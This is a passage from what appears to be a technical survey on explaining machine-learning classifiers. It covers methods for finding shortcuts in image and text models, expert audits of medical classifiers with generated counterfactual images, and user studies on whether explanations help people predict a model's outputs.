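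This result also gives a reviewer little practical help. The shortcut was "unknown" only in the sense that the classifier could make its judgement from images that did not contain it. Someone had to know the shortcut to plant it in the 70 flawed models used for training. A bank validating one credit model does not have 140 similar models whose faults are known, and it would not need a map-reading classifier for a fault it could already test directly. The result is more useful to researchers, since it suggests that better displays could show evidence that people cannot see in current maps.

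### From a suspicion to a test

These experiments with people date from 2016 to 2022 and tested the image classifiers and heat maps of that period, so their numbers don't measure what reviewers can do with current tools. The distinction between known and unknown shortcuts still matters, though. Adebayo and colleagues advise confirming reliance on a tag by choosing an image that contains it and computing the saliency map for the class associated with the tag. A reviewer who knows enough to do that can also cover the tag and run the model again, which tests that reliance more directly.

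A search for shortcuts can therefore use explanations to suggest suspects and rely on other evidence to convict them:

1. List the suspected shortcuts.
2. Find cases in which a suspected cue and the correct label conflict.
3. Compare the model's error rate on those cases with its error rate on similar cases without the cue.
4. Change only the cue and see whether the output moves.

Domain experts and records of how the data was assembled are good sources for the list of suspect features. If the data combines patients from two hospitals, for example, anything that differs between the hospitals' scanners belongs on the list. Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations can add features that nobody thought of.

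Suppose a hospital's tag mostly appears on X-rays of people with pneumonia. The reviewer selects 400 X-rays of people without pneumonia, 40 of which have the tag. The model wrongly reports pneumonia for 12 of the 40 (30%) and for 18 of the other 360 (5%). The gap suggests that the model relies on the tag but does not prove it. The extra errors might instead arise because that hospital has an older scanner that produces hazier images, or because its patients have other lung conditions.

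The reviewer therefore covers the tag on the 12 misread images and reruns the model. If most answers change to "no pneumonia", the tag was probably responsible. If none do, the cause is more likely something else about that hospital's images. Because the patch itself can change the output, the reviewer should also cover an area of the same size elsewhere in each image. Adding the tag to some of the 360 untagged X-rays tests the effect in the other direction, as the spurious score does.

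### Automating the search in text

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system that automates more of this procedure, applying all four steps to text classifiers. Its main test was a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Models can often guess the answer from superficial cues. For instance, a contradiction is more likely when the second sentence contains a negative word such as "never".

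The system starts by giving a language model batches of training examples without their labels and asking it to propose surface patterns. Each proposal includes a short program that checks whether a text has the pattern, so the system can run the program on the whole dataset. From 5,000 examples it produced 625 proposals. After removing duplicates, faulty programs and patterns that did not reliably predict a label, it selected ten.

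It then tested two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, for reliance on each cue. The screening step uses examples that contain the cue but have a different correct label from the one it suggests. If a tested model gives the suggested label unusually often on these examples, the cue passes to the editing step. There, a language model rewrites examples to remove the cue without changing the correct label. The cue's program checks that the cue is gone, and a second language model checks that the label still holds. The system counts a cue as a confirmed shortcut if removing it significantly lowers the tested model's probability for the suggested label.

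| | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Cues selected from the data | 10 | 10 |
| Passed the error-rate screen | 10 | 10 |
| Confirmed by editing | 9 | 6 |

Comparing error rates alone would have attributed ten shortcuts to RoBERTa, four of which the edits did not confirm. Three of those four did affect BERT, so shortcuts found in one model are only possible shortcuts in another, even if both learned from the same data.

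The fourth cue failed the test on both models, although it had the strongest statistical link with a label of all ten cues. It consists of a word such as "always" in the first sentence and one such as "never" in the second. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude from this that a strong correlation in the data does not guarantee reliance. That is true in general, but this cue may not be a clear example. The average drop in probability was 7.4 percentage points, close to the 7.9 for the confirmed negation cue. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, so the test may have had too few cases to confirm reliance.

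The largest effect came from removing the overlap between two sentences that share more than two words, which lowered the probability of "implies" by 15 points. This result also needs care, because an edit that leaves almost no words in common has to rewrite much of a sentence, and the new wording may itself make the model less certain. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit cannot hold every other property of a text fixed. In a check of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label.

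As a control, they ran the system on film reviews, where the strongest cues were words such as "superb" and "stupid". None of the 13 cues it could test across two datasets turned out to be a shortcut. However, the edits had to preserve the review's verdict, so the rewriter could replace "superb" with another compliment. The result therefore shows only that the models did not depend on those particular words. They may still have relied on words of praise and blame in general.

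The system's results for a classifier of toxic online comments were more worrying. Removing religious words lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 43 points on average, and removing words for sexual orientation lowered it by 49. A comment should not count as toxic just because it mentions Muslims or gay people. The system found these cues without using group labels. It covered six of the eight groups the dataset's creators had marked but missed men and women, so an automatic list can be incomplete. A simpler method that selected individual words by their statistical link with toxicity found only insults and none of the eight groups.

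Retraining gave further evidence that these cues mattered. When Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT's final layer on data balanced by the confirmed cues, accuracy for the worst-performing combination of group and label rose from 59.0% to 71.8%.

But the largest drop, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot". Such insults are arguably part of what makes a comment toxic, so many reviewers would see nothing wrong with a model that responds to them. Some of the figures also overstate the effect of individual cues, because the system removed all the cues in a comment together. When it removed them one at a time, BERT's reliance on exclamations was no longer statistically significant.

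### The limits of the search in images

A short program usually can't check images for a pattern as it can with simpler data, and Delzer and Bender showed in April 2026 how hard the same steps can be with images. They worked with five image datasets and prepared four of them in two versions with a strong shortcut. One dataset contained tissue slides from two hospitals, whose images had a pink or a purple tint. In one version, 98% of the slides with cancer came from one hospital and 98% of the healthy slides came from the other. The training set had 800 images and the validation set had 200, sizes that might be typical for a rare disease.

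The resulting model was 99.0% accurate on the validation set. On a test set with equal numbers of healthy and cancerous slides from each hospital, it was 55.3% accurate overall and 9.2% accurate for the worst combination of hospital and diagnosis.

The validation set contained only four slides on which the tint and the diagnosis conflicted, two from each combination. The reported accuracies imply that the model made two errors on the whole set, both on those four slides. If errors fell at random, the chance of this would be about 1 in 3,300. Even with so few cases, a reviewer who suspected the tint and split the data accordingly would have had good reason for alarm.

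Getting all four cases right would have been much weaker evidence, because a model that gets 40% of conflicting cases wrong still has a 13% chance of doing so. A few cases can therefore reveal a severe shortcut but cannot rule out reliance on the wrong feature. The reviewer should look for more conflicting cases or create some by editing, in this example by tinting pink slides purple and purple slides pink.

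Delzer and Bender also tried to find the groups without knowing the shortcut's labels, using SpRAy, the method behind the source-tag discovery. It produced usable groups for only five of the nine dataset versions, and not for the tissue slides just described. It also failed on both versions of a dataset in which the shortcut for blond hair was the person's gender, probably because gender shows in many parts of a face. Some of the successes required extensive tuning, and Delzer and Bender doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have reproduced them. Unwarned participants had the same difficulty in 2022.

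Counterfactual images offered another way to find shortcuts, without anyone having to list the possible cues beforehand. In a set of celebrity photographs, the team had added a watermark that was usually bolder on smiling faces. They then generated images that changed the model's answer from "not smiling" to "smiling". Some of these images added a smile, but others changed only the watermark, making it bolder, which showed that the model was relying on it.

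Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation uses counterfactual images to repair models. A judge picks out the images in which the model's answer changed but the correct label did not, and the model trains on them with the correct label. The method gave the highest average accuracy across groups in six of the nine dataset versions. For the tissue slides, it raised average accuracy from 55.3% to 78.7% and accuracy in the worst group from 9.2% to 45.9%. On the version with a weaker shortcut, average accuracy did not change, and accuracy in the worst group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. A reviewer should therefore repeat the tests on a repaired model before approving it.

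In these experiments, Delzer and Bender used a second model, trained on balanced data without the shortcut, as the judge in place of a human expert. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test human reviewers either, so neither study shows whether people now catch more flawed models than they did in 2022. A hospital checking a model would rarely have a sound one to act as judge, because it could use the sound one instead. It would need specialists to look at the generated images, as dermatologists have done to find shortcuts in skin lesion classifiers.

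## Expert audits with generated counterfactual images

Two research teams have asked specialists to study generated images and work out what medical classifiers rely on. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) audited five classifiers designed to distinguish melanoma from harmless look-alikes. A team at Google studied classifiers for eye photographs and chest X-rays. In both audits, the experts described whatever changes they saw, without starting from a list of suspected shortcuts.

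### Properties without a location

Heat maps largely missed the blurred backgrounds that Adebayo and colleagues planted, and many properties of medical images cause the same difficulty. A pink tint affects every pixel of a photograph, so no region stands out. A mole's darkness, number of colours and pigment pattern all occupy the same pixels, so a map that highlights the mole can't show which of them mattered to the model.

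*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, a dissertation by DeGrave (2024), gives a fuller account of the skin audit. DeGrave tried three kinds of saliency map on one of the classifiers. The maps suggested that it might be responding to the lesion (the mole or other spot), but the methods did not always agree even on that. Generated versions of the same photographs were more informative. Redness, darker pigment and more colours all appeared in the versions that the classifier scored as more malignant.

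A generative adversarial network, or GAN, produced these versions. It consists of a generator, which alters the photograph, and a discriminator, which tries to tell altered photographs from real ones. The generator learns to minimise

$$L_G = L_{\text{real}} + 3\,L_{\text{rec}} + L_{\text{out}}$$

The first term is high when the discriminator identifies the image as artificial. The second measures how well the generator can recover the original image, including from the altered version, and so discourages needless changes. The third measures how far the classifier's output is from the target. A plain counterfactual search has counterparts to the last two terms but no term that keeps the image realistic.

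DeGrave's team chose the value of 3 by eye, starting from a published value of 100 and lowering it until people could see the changes. The images therefore show changes that were enough to move the output, but smaller changes might also have been enough.

### The skin audit step by step

The five classifiers were two phone apps (Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection), two academic models (DeepDerm and ModelDerm) and a slimmed-down re-creation of a competition winner (SIIM-ISIC). The team used one collection of 20,260 dermoscopic images, taken through an instrument that magnifies the skin and shows its deeper layers, and another of 889 ordinary clinical photographs. The team trained a separate generator for each pairing of classifier and collection, ten in all, and each took between a week and a month on one graphics processor.

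For every photograph, a generator made a "benign" version with a target output of 0.05 and a "malignant" version with a target output of 0.95. The dermatologists compared the two versions with each other, not with the original. If a generator slightly softened every image, both versions would be softer, so the dermatologists would not mistake the softening for something the classifier used.

The team then dropped any pair whose two versions did not fall on opposite sides of the classifier's decision threshold, or in which either of two dermatologists saw visual artefacts. To compare the classifiers fairly, they kept a photograph only if its versions passed for all five. That left 100 dermoscopic and 92 clinical photographs, or 960 pairs. A drawback of this rule is that it removes any photograph that even one generator handled badly, and unusual cases may be common among those.

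The same two dermatologists then reviewed the pairs independently and in random order, without knowing which classifier a pair came from or which version was the malignant one. For each pair, they first chose the image that looked more like a melanoma, then listed every difference they noticed and recorded which image had more of it. They used their own words for the first 100 pairs each. The team then grouped these descriptions into a menu, but the dermatologists could still type in anything new. A batch of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would have taken each of them about 24 hours.

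Finally, the team counted how often the dermatologists had noted each attribute. They classified an attribute as pointing towards malignancy if it was stronger in the malignant version at least twice as often as in the benign one.

### What the dermatologists saw

| Attribute | Effect on the classifiers' outputs | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Towards malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Accepted sign of melanoma |
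| More colours in the lesion | Usually towards malignant | Accepted sign |
| Atypical pigment network | Towards malignant for three classifiers on dermoscopic images | Accepted sign |
| Brown spots on the surrounding skin | Direction depended on the classifier | Possible sun damage, but in no diagnostic guideline |
| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards malignant on clinical ones | Not an established sign |
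| Pink tint | Direction depended on the classifier | Probably lighting or camera settings |
| Darker surrounding skin | Towards malignant on clinical images | Unclear: skin tone, shadow or exposure |

A darker lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and the dermatologists noted it in most pairs. ModelDerm, the only classifier that differed in the direction of this change, had never trained on dermoscopic images.

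Some of the suspect attributes are defensible. Brown spots can indicate a history of sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, and DeGrave cites a later study in which melanomas were surrounded by sun-damaged skin more often than harmless moles were. A classifier's reliance on the camera's colour balance is much harder to defend.

The dermatologists and the classifiers mostly agreed about which image in a pair looked more malignant, but ModelDerm's agreement with the dermatologists on dermoscopic images was worse than chance. Scanoma agreed with the dermatologists most closely, although other classifiers were more accurate, so agreement with experts is not a substitute for accuracy.

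The counts are rough because the two dermatologists usually agreed on whether an attribute mattered and in which direction, but not on how often it appeared. Experts also note obvious changes more often than subtle ones that affect the model's output just as much. The table therefore lists attributes to investigate, but the counts behind it are a poor guide to which attribute matters most.

To check the effect of colour without a generator, DeGrave and colleagues changed the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images with a standard formula and reran the classifiers. Making the images pinker shifted DeepDerm's outputs towards benign and Scanoma's towards malignant, as the generated pairs had suggested. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two other formulas gave similar results.

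The same approach failed for brightness. DeGrave describes three ways of brightening or darkening the clinical photographs, and the conclusions varied considerably with the one chosen, so it is unclear whether the classifiers respond to dark skin itself, to poor lighting or to both. A developer would need to know, because a response to dark skin calls for more varied patients, while a response to poor lighting calls for more varied cameras and lighting. The remaining attributes in the table had no direct test, since no formula can add, for example, an atypical pigment network to a lesion without changing anything else.

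### StylEx: one attribute at a time

A pair of images from the skin audit may differ in several ways, so the dermatologists have to separate the changes themselves. The Google team's method, StylEx, separates them beforehand. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues applied it to eight prediction tasks in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023). The classifiers predicted cataract, poor blood-sugar control and low haemoglobin from photographs of the front of the eye; high blood pressure, smoking and sex from photographs of the retina; and abnormality and whether the patient was Black from chest X-rays.

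The StylEx generator represents each image with 5,952 numbers, and changing one number tends to change one visible property. The team discarded the first 2,048, which mostly produced coarse and unrealistic changes. They raised and lowered each remaining number in 1,000 images and recorded how often the classifier's output moved by more than 0.15. After dropping numbers that moved the output in inconsistent directions, they had three to nine attributes per task, 42 in total.

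Some tasks served as positive controls, in which the right answer was already known, and StylEx found it. For cataract, it produced the spoke-shaped cloudiness that ophthalmologists look for. For abnormal X-rays, it enlarged the left side of the heart, and for smoking, it widened the veins of the retina. If it had missed such signs, nobody should have trusted its less familiar findings. But finding real signs doesn't show that the method never produces spurious ones.

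A panel then interpreted the attributes. It included clinicians, machine-learning engineers, social scientists and a specialist in how people use technology. For each attribute, the panel saw five animated examples and the change in the classifier's output. The clinicians wrote their notes first, the social scientists read them and added their own, and everyone then reviewed all the notes before a joint discussion. The panel had a wider range of knowledge than two dermatologists would, but its members' judgements were less independent.

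The eyeliner finding shows why the panel's mix of expertise was useful. Thicker, denser eyeliner raised the predicted chance of low haemoglobin. The engineers described the attribute as eye make-up. A clinician pointed out that low haemoglobin and make-up are both more common among women, so the classifier was probably using eyeliner as a sign of sex. The team had also trained the classifier to predict sex, and the same edit raised the predicted chance that the patient was female. Other panellists noticed that only black eyeliner changed, and asked whether the effect would hold for darker skin or other colours of make-up.

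On chest X-rays, a collar bone that sat higher relative to the top of the lungs lowered the predicted probability that the patient was Black. Collar bones tend to look higher on X-rays taken from the front at a hospital bedside than on those taken from behind with the patient standing. In the records, bedside views made up 68.9% of Black patients' X-rays and 75.9% of white patients', which explained the direction of the effect. The panel had expected Black patients to have more bedside X-rays because of their higher hospitalisation rates, which would have produced the opposite effect.

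That difference is real but small. Based on the study's counts, the view alone would distinguish Black patients' X-rays from all the others with an AUC of about 0.53, compared with 0.96 for the classifier. The position of the collar bone may well influence the classifier, but the view it indicates can explain very little of the classifier's ability to predict race.

The panel had time to review only 15 of the 42 attributes. One expert in each field chose them, partly for how clear and physiologically plausible they looked. Choosing this way is reasonable for a demonstration but risky in validation, because a subtle or implausible change may be the shortcut a reviewer needs to know about. Lang and colleagues also report that experts could see some changes they couldn't describe or explain.

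Descriptions can also be wrong. Darker X-rays raised the prediction of abnormality, and the paper calls the darkening overexposure in one place and underexposure in another. An auditor should keep the images on file with the descriptions.

### Did the images help the experts?

Every dermatologist and panellist saw the generated images, so neither team could compare them with experts who worked without the images. DeGrave's team preferred the images to saliency maps, but this was their impression and they did not measure it. Dermatologists who knew the classifiers' training data might also have suspected lighting and hair without the images. The total number of flaws was unknown in both audits, so the share that the experts missed can't be calculated. The planted-shortcut experiments had both a comparison group and known flaws, but they tested other kinds of explanation.

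The audits produced specific claims that others can check. The claim that the output depends on eyeliner suggests a more obvious experiment than a highlighted eyelid on a heatmap. Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024), in a summary with the same title as the StylEx paper, describe the framework as a way to generate hypotheses, not to establish causes. The panel sorted its findings accordingly, from known associations to probable confounding that needed further investigation.

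Once auditors suspect a specific shortcut, a generator can also help them check for it. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) tests whether classifiers for fluid around the lungs rely on the view from which the X-ray was taken. The researchers built training sets with ten levels of link between view and diagnosis, from 0.50 to 0.95, then generated versions of the test images with the view changed. As the link grew stronger, the AUC declined gradually on the original images but fell towards chance on the altered ones, so testing on the original images alone would have understated the classifiers' reliance on the view.

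Neither the skin audit nor StylEx shows that counterfactual images help a doctor judge a single case. DeGrave says that using them to verify individual decisions would need further study, and Lang and colleagues say their workflow is not a tool for clinical practice.

### One opaque model explaining another

A generator is itself a neural network that nobody fully understands. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object that when a generator alters an image, a reviewer cannot easily tell whether the change reflects the classifier or the generator's own tendencies. Realistic images do not solve this problem, because an image can look real and still contain changes that the classifier ignores. Eye specialists could hardly tell generated images from real ones in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate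 realistic and meaningful counterfactuals for retinal imaging based on diffusion models*, but that does not rule out such changes.

DeGrave's team trained a classifier on skin images without any artificial marks, so nothing in its training linked red dots to melanoma. They then added a red dot to every melanoma in the images used to train the generator. With the original version of their method, the generator altered the dot when it changed an image from benign to malignant. A dermatologist would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on red dots.

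The discriminator caused the fault because it compared each altered image with real images that the classifier scored in the same range, which rewarded the generator for copying anything common among them. The team changed it to compare altered images with real images of every kind. The new generator left the dot unchanged, and the team used it for the audit.

They also retrained a generator from scratch, and the replicas changed the same key attributes. The pink-tint experiment did not use the generator. These are good safeguards, but the red dot was a small, separate mark, and skin tone and lighting are much harder to separate. Generators of this type are also poor at making large changes of shape, so if lesion size rarely changed in the pairs, that is weak evidence that the classifiers ignored it.

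### A method without a generator

Kelly and colleagues propose building the counterfactual from real images that the classifier has already labelled as diseased. For each of these, they find a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce the "diseased" label when everything else is masked. A stricter version also requires that masking those pixels removes the label. They store the results, and then, for a scan that the classifier calls healthy:

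1. They find the most similar scan among the diseased ones and look up its stored pixels.
2. They mark a small rectangle on the healthy scan, centred where those pixels were.
3. They move the values inside the rectangle gradually towards the stored ones, running the classifier after each step.
4. If the label doesn't change, they try a larger rectangle.

The procedure needs no additional training and involves no random choices, and a user can confine the changes to a chosen part of the image. It still depends on settings such as the masking value and the similarity measure, but a reviewer can inspect and vary these. An optional last step smooths the edges of the patch after the classifier's final run, so a reviewer should run the classifier again on the smoothed image.

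The team tested the method on 560 brain scans and 277 skin images that existing classifiers had labelled negative. They counted a success only if the label changed and the new image stayed within a set distance of the original. On one measure of how different two images look to people, the stricter version of the method succeeded for 85% of brain scans at a limit of 0.25 and for 67% of skin images at a limit of 0.48. At tight limits, it succeeded more often than two image generators, a GAN and a diffusion model. At looser limits, the generators succeeded more often on the skin images, but they changed much more of the picture.

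The GAN's results support the objection about generators' tendencies. Its altered images resembled one another far more than the originals did, as if it had learned one transformation and applied it to every image. The comparison isn't entirely even, however, because scoring by closeness favours a method designed to stay close. Kelly and colleagues also ran both generators with their default settings, and the GAN was Mertes, Huber and colleagues' *GANterfactual* (2022), not the modified version from the skin audit.

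*Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026), by contrast, argues for realistic counterfactuals, on the grounds that the smallest possible change does not produce a plausible image and that a believable scan lets a doctor compare the patient's scan with how it ought to look. Kelly and colleagues reply that an audit examines the classifier, not the disease, so a patch that looks nothing like a tumour is worth seeing if it produces the label "tumour". They have not yet tested whether clinicians find the images useful.

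The two approaches also suit different questions. A search that begins with a small rectangle is unlikely to reveal that a classifier responds to a pink tint over the whole photograph, which was one of the skin audit's most useful findings. It is better suited to testing whether a change confined to one place, such as the lower left lung, is enough to alter the diagnosis.

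## Testing whether explanations let people predict a model

An expert who understands what a classifier responds to should be able to predict its output for a new photograph. Simulatability is how well a person can predict a model's outputs, and researchers usually measure it with and without an explanation. It is easier to score than most kinds of understanding because researchers can compare each prediction with the model's output, without establishing the true diagnosis or price.

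### Two kinds of test

In forward simulation, a person sees a new input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and the model's output for it, then predict the output after a stated change. For the loan model, a forward question could describe an applicant with a steady job, high debt and a favoured postcode, and ask for the model's decision. The model refuses this applicant, with a score of 50. A counterfactual question could start from the refused applicant who lacks only the postcode, and ask what would happen if they moved to a favoured postcode but lost their job. The model would still refuse them, with a score of 50.

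Explanations often reveal the output that people are asked to predict. A LIME display can include the model's prediction, so people who see it with the test input can copy it. A counterfactual that shows an applicant how to get a loan also reveals that the model refused the application. An explanation that only encoded the model's output would get a perfect score on a test of how well people predict that output.

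In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) designed their tests so that explanations could not give away the answers. People studied explanations for one set of inputs, then predicted the model's outputs for others. In the counterfactual test, they saw an explanation for the original input and predicted the output for an altered version. Hase and Bansal also compared these predictions with ones the same people had made after studying the same examples without explanations. They required people to answer every question so that a method could not score well by covering only the easy cases.

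As a last precaution, they used equal numbers of inputs the model got right and inputs it got wrong. If a model is right on 80% of the test cases, someone who knows the subject can score 80% at predicting its answers by always giving the true answer. On a balanced set, the same strategy scores 50%.

An explanation can stay in view during the test if it doesn't reveal the output. In Baer and colleagues' experiment with curves, the highlighting marked a place on the curve but did not give the class. In *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for language models, the test questions differ systematically from the examples, so interpolating between the examples is not enough to predict the answers.

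### Five methods on tables and text

Hase and Bansal tested 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. One model predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, and another classified film reviews as positive or negative. In the forward test, each student studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, predicted its outputs for new inputs, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations, and repeated the predictions.

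The five methods were LIME, Anchor, decision boundary, prototype, and a composite of the other four. Anchor gives if-then rules under which the output almost always stays the same. The decision boundary method gives a counterfactual explanation, showing edit by edit how an input reaches the opposite output. The prototype method shows the most similar known case. The table shows how many percentage points students' accuracy changed after they saw the explanations. The first two columns pool both kinds of test, and the last two pool both kinds of data.

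| | Census records | Film reviews | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 70.7% | 62.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Composite | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME on census records and prototypes in the counterfactual test. About one in 20 would pass that threshold by luck even if no method worked, so this is modest evidence that either method helps. The experiment was also too small to dismiss the other methods, since most margins of error were between 8 and 12 points. Some of the gains may come from practice, because every student made the predictions without explanations first.

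The prototype result is of little use to someone validating an existing model. The prototype method is itself a model, so the students who used it were predicting a different system, whereas LIME, Anchor and the decision boundary method can explain any model.

The students also rated the explanations, but their ratings did not predict how much an explanation helped in the counterfactual test. They rated the composite among the best, although it produced no clear gain.

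### Heat maps on three image tasks

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment with images. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks, or roughly 30 per condition. Each person took part in only one condition, so practice in one condition could not affect results in another.

The first task used a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the background, like the one in the original LIME demonstration. The second used a model that sorted leaves into two plant families, which untrained people cannot tell apart by leaf shape. The third used a standard network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes and misclassified half of the photographs that people saw.

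In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's answers and, in most conditions, heat maps. They then predicted the model's answers for seven new images without maps. One group never saw a map. Another saw a placebo, a map computed from the image alone, in case any heat map makes people look more carefully. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds. Bold marks results significantly better than no map.

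| Map during training | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Placebo | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | **85%** | 60% |
| Gradient multiplied by input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | **83%** | 59% |
| SmoothGrad | **74%** | **85%** | 56% |
| Occlusion (covering patches) | **75%** | 83% | 55% |
| Grad-CAM | **82%** | 83% | 54% |

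Attribution can help people predict a model. Grad-CAM added 20 points on the wolves and huskies, where the model relied on a large, easily recognised area of background. But the best method varied by task, and no map helped with the foxes. On the leaves, the placebo group did slightly better than the group without maps, and Colin and colleagues report no significant difference between these groups on any task. Their suggestion from the placebo results that a wrong explanation is worse than none is therefore too strong.

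Colin and colleagues looked for reasons why the maps failed on the fox task. Scores on a deletion test did not explain the failure, and the methods with the best scores were among the least useful on the other two tasks. This doesn't contradict the finding by Baer and colleagues that badly misplaced highlighting stops people from learning, because Colin and colleagues compared standard methods by an automatic score, without knowing which maps were right.

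The researchers' favoured explanation is that a heat map shows people where to look but not what to look for. For example, a map that highlights a fox's ears does not show whether the network responds to pointed ears or broad ones. In support, they found that the more alike the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, the less useful the maps were. This is still a hypothesis, because the study had only three tasks and every method failed on one of them. But it fits the experiment with curves, in which many people performed near chance even with perfectly placed highlighting.

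### Counterfactuals in the Alien Zoo

A counterfactual supplies some of this missing information, because it names a feature and gives a changed value for it. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo*, tested whether counterfactuals help people learn how a model behaves, using a game that nobody could have prior knowledge of. Players fed a pack of aliens by choosing up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a model determined how much the pack grew or shrank. After every second round, all players saw a summary of their last two choices. Half of them also saw, for each choice, a counterfactual that would have produced a better result.

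In the first experiment, with 39 players, choosing more of plant 2 helped only if the player also chose one or two leaves of plant 4 and at least four of plant 5. After 12 rounds, every player without counterfactuals had only two aliens left, the minimum possible. Players with counterfactuals improved and were significantly ahead from round 9. The second experiment, with 43 players, dropped the condition about plant 5. Some players without counterfactuals now improved too, but players with counterfactuals were ahead from round 5.

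The differences are large, but the game is a weaker test of understanding than a prediction task. Each counterfactual was a better choice, so a player could enter it in the next round without knowing why it worked. It also provided information that the other players had little chance of finding. If someone chose leaves at random in the first experiment, plant 2 would make a difference in only 6 of every 49 rounds.

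A quiz after the game gives better evidence of what players learned. Players had to identify which of the five plants mattered. In the first experiment, those with counterfactuals got 3.0 right on average, compared with 1.9 for the others and 2.5 for guessing. In the second, the averages were 3.2 and 3.0, which is not a significant difference. But all the players with counterfactuals recognised that plant 2 mattered, compared with 57% of the others. Counterfactuals seem to have taught people something about the model, but less than the size of their packs would suggest.

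Players with counterfactuals also found their feedback more helpful and easier to use in both experiments. The team's other study, *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022), compared the closest counterfactuals with realistic ones taken from the training data. Among the 74 players analysed, those who saw the closest ones had significantly larger packs in the last two rounds. Despite this difference in performance, the two groups gave almost the same ratings for helpfulness and usability, and did about equally well at identifying the plants that mattered.

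The result from Kuhl and colleagues is weak evidence against realistic counterfactuals in general. They had thinned out the training data so that the realistic counterfactuals would differ from the closest ones, which put the realistic ones further from the player's choice. Players also had no idea what a realistic alien diet looked like, whereas a loan officer knows what a realistic applicant looks like.

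### Newer tests of counterfactuals

Two experiments from 2026 are less encouraging. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 236 people to see point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals, SHAP values or no explanation for a model that priced Dutch houses. A point counterfactual gives one new value per feature, such as a living area of 95 square metres, while an interval counterfactual gives a range, such as 90 to 100.

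Participants first saw 20 houses with the model's price and, except in one group, an explanation. In the forward simulation test that followed, they predicted the model's price for 20 more houses from the description alone, then received the model's price and any explanation as feedback. No group given explanations predicted significantly better than the group without them.

The paper nevertheless claims the "superiority of interval explanations over other tested explanation types" in improving understanding. This claim is based on the first 20 houses, for which people estimated the true price while looking at the model's estimate. The interval group was significantly more accurate than the group without explanations, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the kinds of explanation. In Chen and colleagues' terms, the task measured knowledge of the right answer, not of the model.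 People in the interval group also chose more often to let the model set the price when they had the full description of a house, which may indicate trust but does not show that they could predict the model.

Explanations may still be useful even though the study found no gain in prediction. Everyone saw the model's price for up to 40 houses, so even people without explanations had plenty of examples to learn from. Each counterfactual also showed only what would lower the price by 50,000. But a reviewer who can run the model can collect examples too, so an explanation is only worth adding if the reviewer learns something from it that the examples don't show.

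The experiment therefore neither confirms nor refutes the earlier successes of attribution on census records and of counterfactuals in the Alien Zoo. Hase and Bansal tested trained students on a yes/no output with LIME, while Röber and colleagues tested members of the public on prices with SHAP, and an exact price is harder to predict than a yes/no output.

In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026) asked whether people learn more when they can steer the search for counterfactuals. In a laboratory, 64 students spent 30 minutes exploring a classifier with five unnamed features, and could generate as many sets of ten counterfactuals as they liked. One group used fixed settings. For another, the software randomly varied how readily the search would change each feature. The third group controlled this themselves with sliders, and could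 also exclude features. Afterwards, all the students answered questions about which features mattered, what the model would output for new inputs, and which change would reverse an output.

| Average | Fixed settings | Random settings | Student's own settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test score, out of 10 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| "I understand how the algorithm works", out of 7 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Satisfaction with the explanations, out of 7 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
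| Frustration (higher is worse) | 9.3 | 7.9 | 12.8 |
| Mental demand (higher is worse) | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

Test scores and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Students who controlled the settings explored the most, but they found the work more frustrating than either of the other groups did, and they felt they understood less than students with fixed settings. With about 21 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference in learning. Every group also had counterfactuals, so the experiment cannot show whether they helped.

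The students had no particular suspicion to test, because the features had no meaning. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses postcode has a reason to hold the other features fixed, so these results don't justify taking the controls away from auditors. The results do suggest giving everyone else sensible defaults.

### What readers wrongly infer

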